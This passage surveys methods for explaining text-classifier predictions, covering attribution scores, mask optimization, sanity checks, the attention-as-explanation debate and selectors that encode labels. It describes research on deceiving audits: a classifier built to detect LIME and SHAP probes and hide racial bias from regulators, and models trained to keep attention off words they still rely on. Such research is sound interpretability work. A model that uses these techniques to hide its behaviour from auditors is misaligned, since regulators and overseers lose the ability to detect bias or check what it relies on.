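Here x is the real input, b is the baseline and f is the classifier's output. Along the line from two blanks to "not good", the rate for "not" rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and averages 0.45. The rate for "good" rises from −0.4 to 0.3 and averages −0.05. The two scores add up to 0.40, which equals the difference between the output for the full text (0.9) and for the blanks (0.5).

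LIME, a local surrogate method, needs only the classifier's outputs for altered versions of the text, to which it fits a linear model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write its goal as minimizing

sum over altered texts x′ of π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where g is now the linear model, π gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω is a penalty on the number of words with a non-zero weight. Suppose π is 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each version with one blank and 0.25 for two blanks. Without the penalty, the best linear model starts at 0.19 and adds 0.57 for "not" and 0.07 for "good". It fits poorly, since it gives the two blanks a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.5, but no linear model can represent a negation.

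Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, they start from blanks, restore the words one at a time and record how much each word changes the output. Because the result depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
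| "good" first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The score for "good" is close to zero because two large effects nearly cancel. A two-word text has only four versions to check, but a 20-word text has more than a million, so SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, estimates the values. Its common form, KernelSHAP, samples some of the versions and fits a linear model to them, as LIME does, but takes the weights π from game theory.

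### Methods that disagree

The methods now have three different answers for the same prediction. (Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the formula for p is so simple.)

| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The methods all rank "not" first, but they differ on whether "good" counts for or against the negative label. Krishna and colleagues (2024) call this the "disagreement problem".

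These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the model's output would change if "good" faded slightly from the complete review. The Shapley value divides the difference in output between the review and two blanks among the words, and LIME gives the slope of the best linear approximation. A user who sees "good: −0.05" usually isn't told which of these the number is.

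### From scores to a highlight

If a highlight keeps the k highest-scoring words, every method above highlights only "not" when k is 1. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, object to such isolated words. They think the rationale should include context because "good" has a completely different effect after "not". They argue that it should include context even when there is no negation, so that a reader can see that "good" isn't negated.

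Keeping the top k can also hide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. A late payment raises it by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two features in the joint effect, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted features would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

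Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If two factors are both present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so both would get a score of zero.

### Searching for the highlight directly

Mask optimization skips the word-by-word scores and searches for a good highlight as a whole. In Brinner and Zarrieß's version, called MaRC, every word has a mask value between 0 and 1. The program blends the word with a padding token, a filler that networks learn to ignore, in the proportion that the mask value sets. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimize

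−log p(label | highlighted part) + log p(label | the rest) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

The first two terms favor highlights that are enough to predict the label and leave little evidence for it in the remaining text. Without the penalties, highlighting all of "not good" gives a loss of −ln 0.9 + ln 0.5 = −0.59. Highlighting only "not" gives a lower, and therefore better, loss of −ln 0.6 + ln 0.1 = −1.79, because the remaining "good" strongly suggests a positive label.

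The smoothness penalty discourages such fragments. Each word has a weight w and a width σ, and it adds w · exp(−distance²/σ) to the total that determines a nearby word's mask value. A word with w = 2 and σ = 4 adds 2 to its own total, 1.56 to that of an adjacent word and 0.74 to that of a word two positions away. The penalty favors large widths, so the highlight tends to include whole phrases.

Brinner and Zarrieß compared MaRC with other methods on movie reviews, using one BERT classifier throughout. The first column below shows how well each method's highlights agree with the passages people marked. A marked passage counts as found if the words it shares with a highlighted passage make up more than half of the words the two cover together. For the two gradient methods, the table shows the variant with the better sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

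| Method | Passage agreement (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion (hides parts of the text in turn) | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Gradients | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.287 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

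MaRC's highlights agreed best with people's, though its score of 0.163 is still low. Shapley sampling did clearly best on the other two measures. Brinner and Zarrieß don't find this surprising, because the method scores words by adding them and recording the change in output, which is almost what the measures do. MaRC is also slow, needing hundreds of runs of the network and two to three minutes per text.

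### Explanations of a network with random weights

A highlight can look sensible even if it has little to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by computing explanations for a trained image classifier, replacing its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computing the explanations again. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

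Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its images resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn. The integrated gradients still traced the shapes in the images, and an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

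Several researchers have since questioned what a failed test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

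Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this randomization test is a poor way to rank methods because pure noise, which is different every time, scores very well. They also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it. In their own tests, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients.

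The result for integrated gradients doesn't seem to carry over to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a BERT sentiment classifier, and the similarity between old and new scores fell to around zero. They explain that integrated gradients multiply by the input, which lets the outline of an image show through. With text, the program adds up many values for each word, which cancels out most of this pattern. The test can therefore catch a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

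### A biased classifier that looks fair

Slack and colleagues showed that someone can deceive LIME and SHAP on purpose. They imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let regulators examine it. The regulators use LIME or SHAP, which run the classifier on altered records. Many of these don't look like real ones, so the company can build a classifier that treats the two kinds differently:

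- if the record looks real, use the biased rule;
- if the record looks altered, use a harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues altered real records the way LIME or SHAP would, then trained a standard classifier to distinguish the altered records from the real ones. They tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, using a biased rule that predicted reoffending from race alone and a harmless rule that used a made-up feature unrelated to race.

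With the disguise, LIME ranked the made-up feature first for 100% of the test defendants. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for the made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42. The disguised classifier still made exactly the same predictions for real defendants as the biased rule. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. Race dropped from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up features, and the disguised classifier matched the biased rule in only 91% of cases.

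The attack depends on recognizing altered records. When Slack and colleagues used a poor detector, race appeared at the top of the explanations again. A classifier disguised to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP. The experiments used tables of personal data, not text, and didn't test gradient methods. Researchers have also worked on defenses against this attack, including *SHLIME* (2025). Still, a regulator can't take a LIME or SHAP explanation that shows no bias as proof that a classifier is fair if its owner has a reason to hide something.

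### Testing a model on texts with missing words

A classifier that wasn't built to deceive can also behave differently on altered inputs because they are out-of-distribution. When the classifier above outputs 0.6 for "not ___", we can't tell from the output alone how much of the drop from 0.9 comes from removing "good" and how much comes from how unusual it is for a review to be one word and a gap.

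Brinner and Zarrieß note that neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Some have confidently assigned classes to images that look like random noise, or changed their prediction after a barely visible alteration. Mask optimization is especially vulnerable to this because it searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs. MaRC uses a smoothness penalty partly to guard against this, and its program also adds random noise during the search.

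The choice of filler matters too. Brinner and Zarrieß use padding because networks see it in training alongside every kind of text. But padding normally comes after the end of a text, so a review with padding in the middle is still unusual. For short highlights, unusual inputs make ERASER's sufficiency scores more doubtful than its comprehensiveness scores. If a highlight contains 10% of the words, measuring comprehensiveness removes only those words, while measuring sufficiency removes the other 90%.

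One remedy is to retrain the network on texts with missing words, so that such texts become familiar. But the test then applies to the new network instead of the one that made the prediction. The new network may also learn from the pattern of gaps. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) trained networks on small logic puzzles for which they could list every valid line of reasoning. They compared 12 attribution methods by hiding the low-scoring inputs and retraining the networks. They found that the order of the scores can carry information about the correct class, so a retrained network might do well for reasons unrelated to the content of the highlight.

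### What attribution scores can't reveal

Even if the model's outputs are reliable for every altered input, a score may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their supporters often cite as advantages.

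A user might wrongly conclude from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output. Suppose a model with one input, x, outputs 1.5x − x², with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1. The output is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the real input, so a complete method has to give x a score of +0.5. But raising x to 1.1 would lower the output to 0.44.

The proof generalizes this. For any behavior near the real input and any score, there is a model that has both, because the method also depends on how the model behaves far away, near the baseline. Two models can thus respond in opposite ways to a small increase in income and still give income the same score. Suppose someone uses only the score to decide whether raising income would help. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of a correct yes, and specificity is the worst-case probability of a correct no. The theorem is that

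sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is no better than flipping a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, because the worst-case result covers all possible models and the methods may work better on trained ones. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

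The theorem also does not rule out some uses of these methods. Gradients are fully reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all these methods work if the model is linear. The proof covers inputs that can take many values, not words that are either present or absent, but the same kind of mistake is possible with words. Deleting "good" lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.9 to 0.6, although its Shapley value of −0.05 suggests a slight increase. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model on the inputs that answer it, which takes one extra run for "good".

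### How many runs an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP usually have to work with a small sample of altered texts. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculated how small the sample can be, using the theory of communication over noisy lines. They assume that k of a text's d words matter and that the method has to find out which ones. The information this requires, in bits, is

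log₂ (number of ways to choose k words from d)

Identifying 10 words out of 145, the length of an average beer review, takes about 50 bits of information. Each run of the classifier supplies a limited amount, which depends on how noisy its outputs are. If each run supplied at most half a bit, no method could reliably find the ten words with fewer than about 100 runs. Karakaya and Ercetin proved that when the information needed exceeds what the runs can supply, the probability of an error approaches 1 for any method as the problem grows. When the information needed is below that limit, an exhaustive search succeeds.

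Practical methods need more runs than this minimum. In simulations with 12 features, two of which mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed near the minimum. A regression like LIME's needed more runs, and one like KernelSHAP's needed the most. Scoring larger units reduces the number of runs needed. With 800 runs, a method could locate a face in a photograph divided into about 60 regions, but not when it scored some 10,000 pixels separately. For text, this is a reason to score phrases or sentences instead of words.

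The result depends on the assumption that a short list of words has fixed, additive effects. Karakaya and Ercetin treat everything else, including interactions between words, as noise. Four runs are enough to show everything the classifier does with "not good", but no pair of additive scores can express that behavior.

### Measures that contradict one another

If methods disagree, it seems natural to let a faithfulness measure decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which three measures each choose a different winner. It has four features and a model score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations compete, and the top two features of each become its highlight:

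| Attribution scores | Highlight | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in the model's score when only that feature is missing. The first explanation matches all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But its highlight is the worst on both other measures, because features 1 and 2 alone give a model score of only 1. This result doesn't depend on an unusual model, since adding a feature never lowers the score.

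Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published measures in these terms. Some measures check whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether the output changes when the highlighted features do, and some whether the highlighted features are enough to produce the output. They say the choice between these depends on the explanation's purpose, since the numbers in the table are already exact and more careful measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict.

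## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Many networks compute attention weights on the way to a prediction. Each position in the text gets one weight, and the weights add up to one, so a program can shade the words of a review by weight with almost no extra computation. In the beer-review test, the most heavily weighted words usually came from the right sentences. Unlike LIME scores or Shapley values, the weights are also part of the model's own computation. From 2019, researchers argued about whether that makes them an explanation.

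### A weighted average of positions

When a text reaches an attention layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position. The layer computes a score for each position, raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. This step, called softmax, produces the weights α. The layer's output is the weighted average of the vectors h:

output = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

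In the text "was not good", for example, each word's vector might be a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. Scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 exponentiate to about 1, 2 and 7, so the weights are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the vectors are 0 for "was", −1 for "not" and 1 for "good", the output is about 0.5.

Most networks don't apply attention to separate words like this. An earlier layer has usually read the whole text and adjusted each vector to its context. The BiLSTM, the network in many of the early experiments, does this by passing a running summary through the text in both directions. Afterwards all three numbers might be negative:

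| | was | not | good | Output with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | Output with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| After mixing | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.81 | −0.75 |

With the original weights, "good" gets the darkest shading in both rows. But after mixing, the number at that position is negative only because of "not". The 0.7 applies to the third position rather than to the word "good", and by then that position contains information about the whole phrase. Mixing also makes the weights matter less. Swapping the first and last weights changes the output a lot in the first row but very little in the second.

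### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM classifiers on texts ranging from movie reviews to hospital records. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient score and with the change in output when they deleted the word. To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. These are the averages for one of the two labels in each dataset:

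| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Deletion, BiLSTM | Gradients, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Full movie reviews | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much better there, as one would expect if mixing is a large part of the problem.

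Weak agreement doesn't settle whether attention explains a prediction, since attribution methods also disagree among themselves, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as ground truth. With the BiLSTM, though, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 to 0.69, where 0.69 means the two sets of weights have no position in common. For many texts, the difference was close to 0.69. In one negative review, which includes the words "what a waste of time", the model had put most of its attention on "waste". Weights that were highest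 on "was" instead gave the same 0.01 probability of a positive label, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say the model predicted a negative label because it attended to "waste".

There were exceptions. When a model predicted diabetes from a hospital record, correctly or not, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot, perhaps because a few words are such strong evidence for the diagnosis.

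### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained component computes the model's own weights. An average movie review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

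Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by making all the weights equal. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. If equal weights work nearly as well as learned ones, it means little that other weights do too, so they set aside the two news datasets, including the one with the weakest correlation in the table above.

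Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole rival model to reproduce the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On full movie reviews, a rival reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Trained models can arrive at quite different weights, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this happens less easily than the hand-set weights had suggested.

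They also tested whether the rival's weights were as good as the original's. For this they used a simple network that sees each word without its context, and combined its results using weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights (F1 of the simple network) | Diabetes | Full movie reviews | Movie sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
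| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights clearly aren't arbitrary, since they help a different network find informative words, although the rival's weights did just as well on the anemia records. But helping another network doesn't show which words the BiLSTM itself relied on. Jain and Wiegreffe, who took opposite sides in this dispute, later worked together on FRESH, which can use attention weights in a similar way.

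Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternatives are no objection, and people have to judge the result. If it has to be faithful, they agree that the alternatives are a problem and warn researchers against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

### Removing the most heavily weighted positions

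Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed.

In models that assign attention weights to whole sentences, in 8% to 12% of texts, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was rarer, so the weights contain some information. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label. One reason may be that several sentences in a text often support the same label.

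Serrano and Smith then removed positions one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. They compared this with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each attention weight. For every model with mixing, the gradient order changed the label with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that weigh single words, they often had to remove a large share of the text before the label changed.

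Much less had to be removed when the earlier layer mixed only neighboring words, and even less when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. These results fit the correlations that Jain and Wallace found and are good evidence that attention weights become less informative as information spreads between positions.

### Training a model to hide a word

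The rival models of Wiegreffe and Pinter had to change their weights in general. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep attention away from particular words, such as "she" and "Mr.", by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if those words receive half of the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The penalty depends only on how much attention the words receive, not on whether the model uses them.

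One task was to label Wikipedia biographies as male or female, where the pronouns alone determined the correct label. An ordinary BiLSTM got 100% right and put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 100%, but the pronouns' share of attention fell below a millionth of a percent. A BiLSTM trained without the pronouns reached only 63.3% accuracy, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

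For another task, the researchers selected biographies of surgeons and other physicians so that gender was a useful clue to the occupation. Three graduate students looked at predictions with the attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's, although both models relied on it. They trusted the penalized model's misleading highlights nearly as much as the ordinary model's, rating them 2.67 out of 4 against 3.00. The sample was very small, but the three students agreed almost perfectly.

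Pruthi and colleagues worked out how the models did this. The BiLSTM had copied the information to neighboring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, the BiLSTM still labeled over 99% of biographies correctly. A model that didn't mix information between positions fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which works because a weight of 0.01 on a value of 50 adds as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 1.

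The method didn't always work. On a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. The experiments show that low attention on a word doesn't prove that the model ignores it, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such deception.

### Taking part in the computation and ranking the reasons

Attention weights take part in computing the prediction by construction, and nobody in the dispute denied this. A person reading text shaded by attention weight adds a second claim, that the weights rank the reasons for the prediction, so that a word with a weight of 0.7 mattered more than one with 0.2. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a position's effect also depends on what its vector contains, how long the vector is and what later layers do with the average. The ranking needs further evidence,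 such as tests that remove words.

Unlike attention weights, a hard mask removes the unselected words before the predictor can mix information between words, so the predictor uses only the selected ones. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, but this difference matters less. When Pruthi and colleagues set attention weights to zero, the BiLSTM was barely affected, because information from those words had already moved into the representations of other words. Jain and Wallace exempted models like that of Lei and colleagues from their criticism because the selected words are "by construction responsible" for the output. However, a mask doesn't rank the selected words by importance any more than attention does.

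### Attention in current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute was largely about classifiers. Today's language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they compute many sets of attention weights at each step. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it produces 512 different sets of weights for the same text.

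Much of the weight also goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. A head's weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is useful, and models typically put the surplus there. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which this "attention sink" received 46.7% of a model's attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink is useful because it keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

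Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate how much each token adds to a layer's output:

contribution = weight × (length of the token's vector ÷ length of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.8 on the start marker, whose value is −0.05, and 0.2 on "pleasant", whose value is 1. The output is −0.04 + 0.20 = 0.16. The marker contributes −25% of the output and "pleasant" contributes 125%, although the marker has four times the weight.

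In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contributions across all tokens. With the first token excluded, they accounted for 44.9%, and weight and direction together accounted for 83.4%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed the tokens that different measures ranked highest or lowest in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. In these tests, which excluded sink tokens, raw attention weights predicted the effects of removal worst and contributions predicted them best. The formula is an improvement, but it still describes positions in a single layer, and the vectors at those positions already contain information from other words.

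The sink also shows that a token can affect a prediction without being a reason for it. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's vector, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They think the vector normally cancels out small, irrelevant contributions from many other tokens. A start marker can therefore be important to how the model works, but it would be odd to cite it as the reason for an answer.

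Other recent work found similar gaps between attention and influence. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a small network trained on a number theory problem, with one input for each of a series of whole numbers. The input for 31 had the largest effect on the output when the researchers replaced the network's internal values, yet it got almost no attention in the head they report. The input for 11 was one of the two that got the most attention, but it wasn't among the ten most influential. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word. Attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed.

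Attention weights can still be useful if we first learn which ones to trust. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model read a report on a football game and answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One attention head focused on the three field-goal distances in the report, while others focused on unrelated words. Averaging all the heads hides this difference, and for some models the average is a poor guide to what influenced the answer.

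Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The researchers removed random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They fitted one coefficient per head so that a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts the effect of removing a part. On new texts, AT2 did about as well as methods that need dozens of extra model runs per text, and took less than half the time of a single run. It worked for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly, and for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

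AT2 gets its ranking from the removal experiments, and because it uses attention weights, applying it to new texts takes little compute. Its scores are predictions of the effect of removing part of the text, so for an important case it is still worth removing that part and checking.

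## How selected words can encode the answer instead of the reasons

The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the selected words, but it can use their number and, in many designs, their position in the text as well as their meaning. A selector that has already worked out the label can therefore encode it in how many words it selects or where they appear. The highlighted words then convey the label to the predictor without showing the selector's reasons for it.

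### A predictor that counts words

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a simple model that does this when it labels reviews as positive or negative. It has three parts:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole review and predicts a label.
2. The selector highlights the first word of the review if that label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
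3. The predictor, which receives only the highlighted words, learns to reproduce the classifier's label.

Suppose a review begins "A very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the model highlights "A" when its internal classifier labels the review positive and "A very" when the label is negative. The predictor only has to count the highlighted words to recover the label, so the whole model is as accurate as that classifier.

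The guarantee of the select-then-predict design still holds, since the predictor never receives "ruby". But the classifier does, and changing "ruby" to "murky" might switch its label to negative. The highlight would then grow from one word to two and the prediction would change, though neither highlight contains the changed word. Replacing "A" with "Awful" inside the highlight would not affect the predictor, which only counts the words. The highlight is also short, unbroken and sufficient for the prediction, as Lei and colleagues required.

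A reader would soon notice that "A very" is no reason to dislike a beer. Longer highlights could make the code harder to spot. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector could output all the relevant words in addition to the first one or two, and the predictor could still base its prediction on the beginning alone.

They compare a highlight to the numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer predicts from these numbers alone, yet researchers rarely regard them as an explanation, because the part of the network that produces them is opaque. Highlighted words are easier to read than numbers, but they come with the same guarantee, that the prediction depends on nothing else. Someone who accepts a highlight without knowing why the selector chose it is trusting a black box, just like someone who accepts an ordinary classifier's prediction.

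### One feature can be enough

The word-counting model is a thought experiment with a code that people designed. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that ordinary training objectives favor such codes as well. They studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together to predict the label, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. (A feature is one part of the input, such as a word or a pixel.)

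Their first lemma applies to tasks where the input fully determines the label. If there are at least as many features as labels, a model that reaches the best possible value of the training objective selects at most one feature per input.

In the proof, the selector reads the whole input, works out the label and selects a single feature whose position encodes that label. For star ratings, it could select the first word of a review for one star, the second word for two stars, and so on. The predictor looks up the position and outputs the matching label, so its predictions are perfect. A model that selects two or more features can't predict any better and incurs a higher penalty, so it can't be optimal.

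If the label is uncertain, the predictor should output probabilities. Jethani and colleagues show that the choice of features can transmit those too. A 145-word review has 10,586 possible masks that select at most two words. If each mask stands for a different probability, the selector can transmit the probability of a positive label in steps of about 0.0001.

The beer reviews illustrate how strong the incentive can be. With the penalty weights used earlier, selecting two sensible phrases with 20 words in total adds 0.0084 to the loss. Selecting one word in the middle of the text adds only 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015. If the predictor can identify that word's position, the 145 possible positions are enough to encode any rating between 0 and 1 with an error of less than 0.004. Even so, the selector of Lei and colleagues mostly picked words from the right sentences, so training doesn't necessarily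 find a code just because it would have a lower loss.

Jethani and colleagues found that the selection encoded the answer in an experiment with handwritten digits. They tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together and lets the user limit the number of selected features. They tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels per image and chose the lowest that kept accuracy within 5% of a network that saw the full image. That limit was one pixel, with which L2X identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for the full-image network.

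The information must be in the choice of pixel, because the content of one pixel can't explain this result. If the selector always chose the same pixel, and pixels were either dark or light, the predictor could give only two answers and would be right about a fifth of the time at best. A 28 × 28 image offers 784 choices, which can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

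The usable capacity may be lower than 9.6 bits. L2X sets unselected pixels to zero, so a selected pixel that was already zero looks the same as an unselected one, and the selector may be limited to pixels that contain ink. But it needs only ten distinguishable choices. In text, the choice of one word out of 145 can carry about 7.2 bits, well over the one bit needed for a positive or negative label.

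Selections can also encode the answer in less extreme ways. In a similar method the researchers built for comparison, the selector marked few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7. On chest X-rays, L2X detected enlarged hearts with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a network given the full image, even though L2X's selections omitted many pixels that matter for the diagnosis.

### Features that only decide what else matters

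The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues describes a subtler failure, in which the selected features are relevant but an important one is missing. Their example is a patient with chest pain. Doctors measure troponin in the blood to detect injury to the heart. If the level is abnormal, images of the heart best predict the patient's risk of dying. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray might be more informative.

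A selector can use the troponin level to select either the heart images or the X-ray. The predictor then doesn't need the troponin level, because the kind of image it receives indicates which case applies. A doctor reading the explanation sees only a heart scan and doesn't learn that a blood test determined how the model assessed the patient.

The lemma applies when some features determine which others the label depends on, and that set of others is different in each case. The proof compares two selectors. One selects the determining features and the set they point to, and the other selects only the set. Both allow equally good predictions, because the set alone identifies the case. The second selector has a lower penalty, so the training objective favors leaving out the determining features.

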